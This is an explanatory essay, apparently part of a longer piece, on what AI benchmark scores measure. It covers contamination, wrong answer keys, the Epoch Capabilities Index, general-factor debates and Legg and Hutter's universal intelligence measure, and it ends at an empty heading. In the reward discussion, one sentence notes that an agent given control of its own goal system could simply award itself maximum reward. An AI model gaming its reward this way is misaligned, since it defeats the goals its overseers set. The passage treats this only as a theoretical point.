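*LabOPBench* (2026), a benchmark of laboratory decisions, shows some of the mistakes that GPQA does not detect. Experts examined 266 responses that received less than full marks, from three models that score between 90% and 95% on GPQA Diamond, and found errors in 159 of them. Some models misread chemical signals, and some chose the wrong experimental step after misdiagnosing the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the three on GPQA Diamond, had the most responses below full marks, though the counts were close (94, 89 and 83). *Science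 Edge Evaluation* (2026), a test aimed at scientific discovery, analyzes 517 wrong answers from GPT-6 Astra, a newer model. Neither paper's error count gives a success rate, so these results show only that some gaps remain.

Greg Burnham leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. On its podcast, he said that a high score means a model can solve a self-contained graduate-level science problem, even one that takes a specialist, and that listeners should work out for themselves how much this would help a scientist. Such a model may well be able to do PhD-level science, but the evidence for that has to come from the scientific work it does.

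### How a score can mislead

Researchers call it contamination when test questions, or close variants of them, get into a model's training data. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) discusses GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths problems. When other researchers tested models on a new set of similar problems, scores fell significantly, and Bean and colleagues think contamination was the likely cause. They add that if developers keep whichever methods raise the score, over the years they end up with methods suited to that particular test, which contaminates it even if they copy none of its questions.

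However, a lower score on new questions does not prove contamination, because slight differences between the old and new tests can also lower scores. ImageNet, the dominant computer vision benchmark of the 2010s, tests whether models can sort photographs from the web into 1,000 classes. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure, and well-known models scored about 11–14% lower on it. Freiesleben and Zezulka explain that if the cause had been years of tuning models to the old photographs, the gap should have held steady or grown over time. Instead, it was smaller for newer, more accurate models. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slight differences in how they had collected the pictures.

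A model may also take a shortcut, getting the right answers without having the property the test is meant to measure. In BBQ, a test of social bias, one question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reads carelessly, and a model that reads carefully can answer correctly whatever its prejudices. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models across 56 benchmarks. Rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with rankings on reasoning tests than with those on other bias tests, with an average correlation 0.15 higher (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

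Desai and colleagues point out that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers publish for a new commercial model, so a company could announce that its model had become less biased when the model had only become better at reading. In another of their examples, a fairness test, models use details such as age, race, sex and education to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The test penalises models whose predictions differ between groups, so a model may do worse because its predictions reflect income inequality more accurately.

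Lacking a skill that a benchmark isn't meant to test can also lower a model's score. Epoch AI gives no credit on GPQA Diamond for an answer in the wrong format, so a model that keeps getting the format wrong may score below random guessing. That score would not be evidence of how much chemistry the model knows.

The tasks may also be unrepresentative, which was Raji and colleagues' main complaint in 2021. In January of that year, Microsoft announced that one of its models had beaten the human score on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, and called this an important milestone toward general AI. Raji and colleagues compared such benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* picture book that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. The museum has rooms such as a Tall Hall and a room for carrots, but the rest of the world is outside, behind a door marked "Everything Else."

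The contents of GLUE and ImageNet were not chosen very carefully. GLUE's eight or nine tasks came from 30 proposals gathered in an informal survey of its creators' colleagues. Some proposals were dropped for practical reasons such as licensing and awkward file formats. Of the ImageNet pictures whose origin researchers could trace, 45% came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Dog breeds make up 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Raji and colleagues concluded that no data set could stand for general ability and that adding more tasks or categories would not help.

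A small benchmark could represent a much larger set of tasks if it sampled them fairly. Pollsters can do this with millions of voters by asking a thousand of them, because they know roughly who the voters are. But nobody has a list of all the tasks that call for intelligence, or an agreed way to weight them, so nobody can draw a fair sample or tell how close a given benchmark comes to one. The examples in Raji and colleagues' paper are old, and today's benchmarks cover far more tasks than GLUE did, but the paper's conclusion still holds for any benchmark whose makers claim to represent intelligence in general without saying what they sampled from.

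Finally, the answer key may be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models on statistics exams and rechecked every multiple-choice question on which at most one model had matched the official answer. In a high school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions, two of the official answers were wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used statistics to pick out suspicious questions for an expert, who found 16 invalid ones that an earlier round of corrections had missed. Some of the faulty answers were calculated as if depreciation were a fixed loss each year, but a car that loses 10% of its value every year loses less in the second year than in the first. In ImageNet, about a fifth of the pictures have more than one plausible label.

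Errors in the answer key matter most near the top of the scale. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged 6 of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions it analysed. Typically, weaker models had guessed and stronger models had agreed on the same "wrong" option. Either the key is mistaken or the option is a very good trap, and it takes a specialist to tell which. The leading model missed only about nine questions, so six wrong keys could account for most of its errors. A perfect score on a test with wrong keys would be a reason to suspect that the model had memorised the key, because good reasoning would have led it to different answers on those questions.

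### How benchmark makers support their claims

Bean and colleagues also looked at how well benchmark makers guard against these problems. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences up to 2024, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark for language models. Most of these papers (78.2%) defined what they were trying to measure, but almost half of the definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12.3% took all their questions from data that happened to be easy to get, and another 27.0% took some of them that way. Only 16.0% of the papers used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what they said it did.

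The exact percentages are uncertain, because two experts reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A benchmark may also be good even if its authors never defended it. But its users have to find the missing evidence themselves, and few are likely to do so before quoting the score.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, which range from defining what the test should measure to justifying the finished test. One is to measure side skills separately, so that evaluators can tell a model that reasons badly from one that cannot follow a strict answer format. Another is to keep some questions secret to check for contamination. They also recommend studying the errors models make. It is a good sign if most failures on a reasoning test come from faulty reasoning, but the test needs work if they come from misread instructions.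 They consider GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but are more doubtful that it measures logical reasoning.

### What scores do predict

Burnham thinks critics expect too much of benchmarks. In his view, a model that does well on a benchmark without having been trained on the answers will do well on similar tasks, which is useful to know if people care about those tasks. His example is GDPval, a set of work tasks from OpenAI whose name makes people think of economic output. In each self-contained task, a model gets the documents it needs and produces another document. Rising scores on GDPval match Burnham's experience that models have become much better at writing reports that would take him less than a day. He never took those scores to mean that whole jobs were about to disappear.

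His colleague Tom Adamczewski is less comfortable. He said that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer questions like those in GPQA, he would have predicted much larger economic effects than had appeared by the time models got about half of them right. He admitted that this was partly naivety, but he suspects that something in long, messy real-world work is hard to turn into a test. He also pointed out that Burnham's rule depends on what counts as a similar task, which is hard to say in advance. This seems to me to limit the rule, but I don't think it's a reason to give up on it.

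The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks on different grounds. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he argues that models usually keep the same order from one data set to another, although their scores do not carry over, even to a similar data set. Models that did better on ImageNet also did better on many other sets of images. Researchers built a data set called ImageNot, which matched ImageNet in size and differed from it as much as possible in everything else. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order. The models in Recht's experiment also kept their order when their scores fell.

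Freiesleben and Zezulka likewise reject the inference from a model's error rate on ImageNet to its error rate on images in general, but accept that a model which ranks higher on ImageNet is probably better at classifying images. The ranking is enough for engineers, who mostly need to know which of two designs to develop further, but it is much less help with general intelligence. A perfectly reliable ranking of ten chess programs would show which was best at chess, even if none of them could do anything else.

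Hardt also warns that rankings of language models are less stable than those of the ImageNet era. One reason is that training on the web prepares models unevenly, so he proposes training every model on the same practice material before comparing them. The other is that modern benchmarks often combine many tasks into one ranking, which can then depend on models that are not serious contenders.

Suppose a benchmark ranks models A and B on three tasks, and the model with the lowest sum of ranks wins. A comes first on two tasks and B on the third, so A wins with a total of 4 to B's 5. Two weaker models are then added. They rank below both A and B on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third, which pushes A down to fourth on that task. A's total rises to 6 and B's stays at 5, so B now leads, although neither model has changed. This could not happen if a single ability determined performance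 on all three tasks, because every task would then rank the models in the same order.

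## Whether one general ability lies behind the scores

Benchmarks sometimes rank models differently, but on the whole their rankings are similar. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means identical rankings. For pairs from different fields, such as mathematics and coding, the median is still 0.68. Psychologists found a similar pattern in people more than a century ago, and they still disagree about what it means.

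### Spearman's general factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. He proposed that a single quantity, *g*, lay behind performance on all of them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) recounts that later researchers found the same correlations in many populations and sets of tests, and found that *g* predicts educational attainment and job performance.

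A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation among scores on different tests. To extract one, a researcher puts all the tests on a common scale and assumes that each person's score has two parts:

score on a test = (the test's loading × the person's *g*) + a remainder

A test's loading measures how strongly its scores depend on *g*. The rest of the score reflects luck and whatever is peculiar to that test, and is uncorrelated with *g* and with the remainders on other tests. Two tests can therefore correlate only through *g*, and their correlation equals the product of their loadings. Suppose vocabulary and arithmetic correlate at 0.72, vocabulary and memory at 0.63, and arithmetic and memory at 0.56. Loadings of 0.9 for vocabulary, 0.8 for arithmetic and 0.7 for memory reproduce all three correlations (for example, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72). The square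 of a loading is the share of that test's variance that *g* accounts for. In this example, the average share is about 65%.

Three loadings can fit most sets of three positive correlations, so the assumption of a single factor can't really be checked without a fourth test. If a puzzle test correlates with vocabulary at 0.54, its loading must be 0.6, and it should then correlate with arithmetic at 0.48 and with memory at 0.42. If it doesn't, one factor is not enough to explain the correlations. Krakauer reports that the leading dimension typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human tests.

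These calculations use only differences between people. If everyone in a population had the same abilities, *g* would disappear, although each person's mind would work just as before. Cars probably have a general factor too, since expensive ones tend to have better engines, brakes and seats, but no single part of a car supplies its general quality. Spearman's view of *g* as a kind of mental energy is a further claim about what causes the correlations.

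The factor also depends on which models or people are included. Epoch AI warns that one of its data sets runs from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test, which raises the correlations between tests. Adding people lowers them. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) points out that most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and little better than chance on questions like GPQA's, while many models do the reverse, so no single scale can rank both groups correctly. The lab predicted scores better with four dimensions than with one, although it had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations and needed extra assumptions to get a stable answer.

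A task that every model fails contributes nothing to the general factor, because it produces no differences between models. The scores of current models could therefore show a very strong general factor even if the models all shared a large gap in their abilities.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the correlations between benchmarks to give each model a single number, its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). One purpose is to follow progress for longer than any one benchmark allows, since the old benchmarks are saturated and weak models score near zero on the new ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that each model *m* has a capability *C* and that each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, related by

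score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope measures how fast scores rise with capability around that point, and it is steep when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard.

Suppose that model A has a capability of 1 and model B a capability of 2. They take two benchmarks:

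| | Easy benchmark (*D* = 0, *α* = 1) | Hard benchmark (*D* = 2, *α* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (*C* = 1) | 73% | 12% |
| Model B (*C* = 2) | 88% | 50% |

The same difference in capability produces a gap of 15 points on one benchmark and 38 on the other. Suppose that A took only the easy benchmark and scored 73%, while B took only the hard one and scored 50%. Solving the equation for capability gives *C* = *D* + ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) / *α*, where *s* is the score. The result is about 1 for A and exactly 2 for B, so B is the more capable model despite its lower score, even though the two never took the same test. The difficulties and slopes have to come from other models that took both benchmarks.

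Nobody knows these numbers in advance, so Ho and colleagues had a computer adjust them all together until the predicted scores came as close as possible to the real ones. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer.

A single dimension fitted the scores fairly well. It accounted for an average of 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Its prediction errors differed between model families. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot fully describe what a model can do, and that they chose one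 for simplicity.

### Whether equal steps are equal gains

Epoch AI now sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. It describes the index as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) objects that the index can rank models but not measure the distances between them.

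The distances between models depend on the choice of curve. On the easy benchmark above, a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 73% to 88% both count as one unit of capability because of the sigmoid's shape. With a straight line, the first rise (23 points) would count for about 1.5 times as much as the second (15 points). Ho and colleagues tried a line that goes flat at 0% and 100%, and it fitted their data about as well as the sigmoid did. Lewis accepts that switching between these curves changes the overall picture little, but worries more about the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape. If each benchmark can have its own shape, the data determine only the order of the models.

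This matters most for claims about the speed of progress. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capabilities improved almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Around that time, developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and benchmark makers released many reasoning tests. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. He suggests that the new tests may have made progress look faster than it was, but calls this evidence far from conclusive, since models may really have improved faster.

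One reply is to use measures that have natural units. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, shares the objection to most benchmark scores but is less concerned about those that estimate a real-world quantity, such as the profits an AI agent makes. The best-known example is the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a person. Because the unit is time, a two-hour horizon is twice a one-hour horizon, whichever curve one prefers.

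Lewis answers that hours are units of task length, and ability need not be proportional to them. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, this one update would have added more capability than all previous AI research. Taking the logarithm of the time avoids that conclusion, but the logarithm is also a choice of curve. A manager can still use the untransformed minutes to decide whether to give a model a day's programming, but they don't show how much more intelligent one model is than another.

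### Why scores might rise together

The objection about units doesn't affect the order of the models, which still needs an explanation. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do on tasks that look unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each takes separate work. Customers want models that are good at everything, so companies do all of that work before each release and the scores rise together, much as good brakes and comfortable seats go together in cars.

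Burnham sees examples of both in the history of AI. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next piece of text, but they overtook specialised programs on one language task after another. In August 2026, Burnham still treated the question as open in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued from 1916 that overlap between tests could also produce a general factor without a general ability. Suppose people have 100 skills, and being good at one is unrelated to being good at another. Each test draws on 60 of the skills, picked at random, and a person's score is the sum of their levels on those 60.

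If each skill has a variance of 1, each test has a variance of 60. Any given skill has a 60% chance of being in the first test and a 60% chance of being in the second, so two tests share about 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 skills. Only the shared skills make the scores vary together, so the covariance is 36, and the correlation is

36 / √(60 × 60) = 36 / 60 = 0.6.

Every pair of tests therefore correlates at about 0.6. A single factor with a loading of about 0.77 on every test would fit the scores very well (0.77 × 0.77 ≈ 0.6) and account for about 60% of the variance, as much as *g* does in people. Yet the model contains no general ability. With ten tests, the chance that a given skill is in all of them is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, so on average fewer than one of the 100 skills is common to all ten.

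The factor in Thomson's model is still a useful summary because it roughly reflects a person's average level across the 100 skills. But a teacher could not raise every score by training one skill, since that would slightly raise the scores on only about 60% of the tests.

In Thomson's model the skills are independent and the tests overlap, whereas in Burnham's contingent world the tests may have nothing in common, and the skills improve together because companies work on all of them. Both explanations could be true of language models, since nearly every benchmark requires a model to read and follow instructions, and every large developer wants good scores in many fields.

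### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Researchers have repeatedly found a strong general factor, but all three explanations predict one, so the finding does not show which is correct. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that explains 75% of the variance among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%, with up to three factors stronger than chance would produce. Burnham found that the general factor explained only about half the variance in the data behind the ECI. The studies used different models, tests and methods, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

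Krakauer checked how much of the factor comes from newer models being better at everything. For 19 models on five benchmarks, one dimension accounted for 90% of the variance. After Krakauer subtracted the average improvement over time, it still accounted for 77%, so models that did well for their release date on one benchmark usually did well for their date on the others. This suggests that release date isn't the whole explanation, but the same result might occur if richer companies spent more on every field.

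Krakauer also argues that the factor has weakened since developers introduced reasoning models, because its share on four benchmarks fell from 92% to 64%. But the 64% figure is based on four models, which is too few to establish a decline.

Larger studies find smaller factors alongside the general one. For *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, hid some of the scores and tried to predict them from the rest. The predictions were best with two factors. The first ran from weak models to strong ones and affected all 133 benchmarks in the same direction. The second separated fields, with coding and long documents at one end and competition mathematics and web research by AI agents at the other. Burnham had found a similar but weaker second dimension and named it "Claudiness" because the models at one end were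 Anthropic's, which were good at long practical tasks on a computer and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Burnham takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding and the benefits did not fully carry over to mathematics.

Better evidence would come from changing one thing about a model and seeing which scores change. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this with more than 4,000 openly available models and six benchmarks. It separates a general factor from a factor specific to each benchmark, and accounts for who submitted the models and how they tuned them. Larger models scored much higher on the general factor. The specific factors hardly changed with size, except the one for a test of broad knowledge. Models tuned to follow instructions scored much higher on the factor specific to an instruction-following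 test, but slightly lower on the general one.

Developers therefore seem to have at least one way to improve models broadly and others that improve them only narrowly. The effect of size fits the deep world best, because making a model larger does not prepare it for any particular benchmark. This effect does not prove that a single ability exists, since a larger model might be better at each of Thomson's 100 skills.

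Another approach uses tests that developers had little reason to prepare for. Ho and colleagues estimated capability twice, once using benchmarks that major developers had reported and once using benchmarks that none of them had. Estimates from the reported benchmarks were only 0.12 units higher, equivalent to two or three months of progress, and a gap that size could easily arise by chance. If companies had improved only what they advertised, the gap should have been larger. The comparison is weak, though, because the unreported benchmarks also cover coding, games and reasoning, and training for one coding test may help with another.

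Burnham therefore suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether it follows the general factor. However, outsiders do not know what a model saw in training, so they cannot be sure what is unusual for it. Epoch AI has tried this with puzzles from a game it keeps secret. Models have improved at these puzzles, although it seems unlikely that anyone trained them on that game. Models also write large programs nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Both results suggest that some of the improvement carries over to tasks nobody prepared the models for, though Burnham thinks it is less clear how far this extends, particularly to work that is hard to check.

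A developer could test the explanations more directly by giving copies of one model extra training, each in a different field, and then running every copy on every test. In the deep world, extra training that worked in chemistry would also raise scores in law and chess. In the contingent world, it would raise only the chemistry scores. In Thomson's model, it would raise the score on each test to the extent that the test used the same skills. The answer matters most for tasks that nobody has thought to train for. In the contingent world, a company with enough money could raise its model's score on every benchmark anyone wrote without making the model better at the next unfamiliar task.

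## Performance averaged over all possible environments

A company could not prepare its model for a test that included every possible task, as it can for individual benchmarks. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, bases a definition of intelligence on such a test. It defines intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and expresses this definition as a formula.

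### The formula

An environment is anything an agent acts in and receives observations and rewards from. One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The guesses are the agent's actions, the fallen coins are its observations, and the money is its reward. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and guess differently.

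An agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in the set *E*.

- *π* is the agent, described only by how it chooses each action in light of everything that has happened so far.
- *μ* is an environment, and *E* contains every environment that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
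- *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of program halves it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the final score.

*K* measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A string of a trillion zeros has a low *K* because a very short program can print it, while a long string of random digits has a high *K* because no program much shorter than the string can print it. A program's length depends on its language, so the definition also needs a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program and fixes how long each one is.

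The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments, and equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation of the data is the best. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. For example, the natural continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58.

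On this measure, Deep Blue scores very low because it does well only at chess, which has a small weight. A crude program that records which action led to reward after each observation scores higher, since it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment it might be in, weights each by its simplicity and its fit with past observations, and picks the action with the greatest expected reward.

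### Two agents and two reference machines

Suppose the shortest program for the coin game is 3 bits long and the shortest program for a maze is 10. (Real programs would be much longer, but only the difference in length affects this comparison.) Agent A earns the full reward of 1 in the coin game and nothing in the maze. Agent B does the reverse, and the two do equally well in every other environment. On a second reference machine, the two program lengths are swapped, and the agents still tie in the other environments.

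| | *K* of coin game | *K* of maze | A's score from the two | B's score from the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 3 | 10 | 2⁻³ = 0.125 | 2⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 |
| Second machine | 10 | 3 | 2⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 | 2⁻³ = 0.125 |

A is the more intelligent agent on the first machine and B on the second, although neither agent has changed.

By a well-known theorem, changing the machine changes *K* by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. A difference of seven bits is negligible for a file whose shortest program has a million bits, but in Υ it multiplies or divides an environment's weight by 2⁷, or 128.

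### Why some weighting is unavoidable

With a finite set of problems, an evaluator could try to avoid choosing how much weight each one gets by counting them all equally. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that all search methods then perform equally well on average. Their no-free-lunch theorem applies to methods that look for the highest value of an unknown function by checking one input at a time, never the same one twice, and it averages uniformly over all possible functions. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) points out that a method that moves towards higher values then takes as long, on average, to find the maximum as one that moves towards lower values.

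Suppose three boxes stand in a row, each either empty or holding a coin, and all eight possible arrangements are equally likely. If a player finds a coin in the first box, four arrangements remain, and each of the other two boxes holds a coin in two of them. The discovery therefore doesn't help the player choose which box to open next. If coins tended to lie side by side, the neighbouring box would be the better choice, but then the eight arrangements would not be equally likely.

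Comparing two methods would not require weights if one did at least as well as the other on every problem and better on some. The theorem rules this out across all functions, because the better method would then have a higher uniform average. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves a similar result for agents. For any agent, even one that does nothing, no other agent does at least as well in every computable environment and better in at least one. Any ranking of agents over all environments therefore depends on the weight given to each environment.

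*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) goes further and uses the theorem to argue against any definition of AGI that covers everything computable. It calls Legg and Hutter's definition "not feasible", and adds that a system with finite energy would have almost none for each task if it divided that energy among infinitely many tasks.

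Legg and Hutter had answered the first point in 2007. The no-free-lunch theorem assumes that all environments are weighted equally, which their definition does not do. The point about energy assumes that every task needs its own share of energy, but one method can cover many tasks, as the school method of addition does for infinitely many sums.

Weighting by simplicity doesn't guarantee a large advantage, though. Everitt and colleagues proved that some search methods beat others under such weights, but that, under weak assumptions, no computable method finds the maximum much faster than random search. Their result covers this kind of search, not agents in general.

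### Objections to the measure

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. To be sure of *K*, one would have to rule out every shorter program, and no general method can tell which of those programs will run forever. Legg and Hutter reply that Υ is a definition, not a test, and they compare it with the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, so statisticians check for many. If randomness were defined as passing those checks, a regular sequence constructed to pass them all would count as random.

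Υ is difficult to calculate, but that is no reason to reject it as a definition. A practical test could run an agent in a large sample of simulated environments and replace *K* with a computable measure that also counts a program's running time. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) tried to make the definition usable. Legg and Hutter foresaw a form of contamination here too. If a tester went through the environments from the shortest program to the longest without resetting the agent each time, the agent might learn the order.

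The choice of reference machine is a much more serious problem, because it affects the definition itself. Leike and Hutter showed that changing the machine can greatly change an agent's score. For example, an AIXI built for one machine might face an environment where its first action leads to a reward of 0 forever, while any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. A different machine can give this environment 99.9% of the total weight, so that AIXI scores at most 0.001 and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. Every other environment keeps a thousandth of its old weight, which amounts to making its program about ten bits longer. Leike and Hutter also proved that for some reference machine, doing nothing earns almost the highest possible score.

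Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different machine could change the ranking, but they expected little effect on highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One researcher tried to pick out the machines that other machines can simulate most easily, but the calculation had no stable answer. Requiring a short translation to some standard machine still leaves the standard to be chosen. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

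Even with the reference machine settled, someone could reject the preference for simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights. The preference also gives oddly tiny weights to the tasks people care about. A job whose shortest description took 100 bytes, or 800 bits, would have a weight of 2⁻⁸⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²⁴¹, and real jobs would surely need far longer descriptions. A machine could learn any one of them perfectly without noticeably changing its score, unless it also improved at a great many other things.

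The reward, too, comes from outside the agent. Legg and Hutter say that the agent's goal is fixed in one sense, since it always seeks reward, and flexible in another, since each environment can reward something different. They admit that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets events and issues rewards. But they would not give the agent control of it, because the perfect agent could then simply award itself the maximum. (Whether a rational agent needs a fixed goal at all is a separate dispute.)

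Leike and Hutter describe a version of AIXI that minimises reward as skilfully as AIXI maximises it. It has the lowest Υ score of any agent, below one that acts at random. Yet someone who watched it avoid every reward in thousands of unfamiliar games would be unlikely to call it unintelligent. Υ therefore measures how well an agent achieves one particular goal, and an agent with other goals can score badly however well it understands its environment.

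Finally, Υ does not account for the time and memory an agent uses. Legg and Hutter regard a limit on resources as "either superfluous, or wrong" in a definition of intelligence. They argue that if limits are unavoidable, the definition need not mention them, and that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. People also don't think that a rat with human abilities would be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Υ does give higher scores to agents that learn from little experience, an ability that the AI researcher François Chollet later made central to his own definition.

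This position commits Legg and Hutter to counting Block's lookup machine as intelligent. They accept this because they do not care how a gigantic table works, as long as it works in a wide range of environments. Leike and Hutter's proofs imply that a table can score arbitrarily close to AIXI on Υ if it stores AIXI's actions for a long enough opening period and then repeats one action forever. Anyone who considers Block's machine unintelligent will object to Υ for rating such a table so highly.

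People who argue about whether humans are general also disagree about resource limits. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes a public exchange in December 2025. LeCun, a Turing Award winner and one of Goldfeder's co-authors, said that people only seem general to themselves and pointed to how badly they play chess compared with computers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but he used "general" to mean that a system could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

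Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time and memory, and within those limits can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems. Their claim and Hassabis's could both be true, because his is about what a system could learn without such limits and theirs is about what it can learn within them. Benchmarks cannot directly measure what a system could learn without limits, because every test has to end.

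### Generality up to a level of difficulty

*AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) looks for a compromise between uniform weights, which give all methods the same average performance, and weights based on the length of a task's program. It groups tasks by difficulty and, at each level, treats every possible solution as equally likely. With this weighting, some agents can be better than others in general.

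He and his colleagues have also used difficulty to separate generality from capability. They plot the share of tasks that an agent solves at each level of difficulty, starting from zero. Its capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve. An agent is fully general if it solves every task up to some level and none beyond it. To measure how far an agent departs from this pattern, they calculate its spread,

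*S* = √(Ψ(2*H* − Ψ)),

where *H* is the average difficulty of its successes, with each level counted equally. Generality is 1/*S*.

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. One agent solves everything up to level 5 and nothing harder. Its capability is 5, the average difficulty of its successes is 2.5, its spread is 0 and its generality is infinite. A second agent solves only the verbal tasks, which make up half the tasks at each level. Its capability is also 5, but the average difficulty of its successes is 5, so its spread is √(5 × 5) = 5 and its generality is 0.2. A simple household assistant that did all the easy tasks and nothing else could have high generality and low capability.

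Unlike Spearman's general factor, this measure can describe a single agent. The researchers applied it to 48 people and 12 programs that had to complete series of letters. Two programs that relied on arithmetic progressions solved some of the hard series but missed easier ones with other patterns. These programs were highly capable but less general than most of the people. In a maze test with 496 people, capability and generality were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03.

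The measure needs a scale of difficulty, and different scales can give different answers. When the researchers compared 419 programs that identify species of iris, a type of decision tree was the most general on one scale and a different kind of program was the most general on another. For letter series, they could calculate difficulty from the length and running time of a program that produces the series. It is much less clear how to put proving a theorem and comforting a child on one scale. Evaluators could count how many systems fail at each task, but then the result again depends on which systems they include.

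### The argument that AGI is relative

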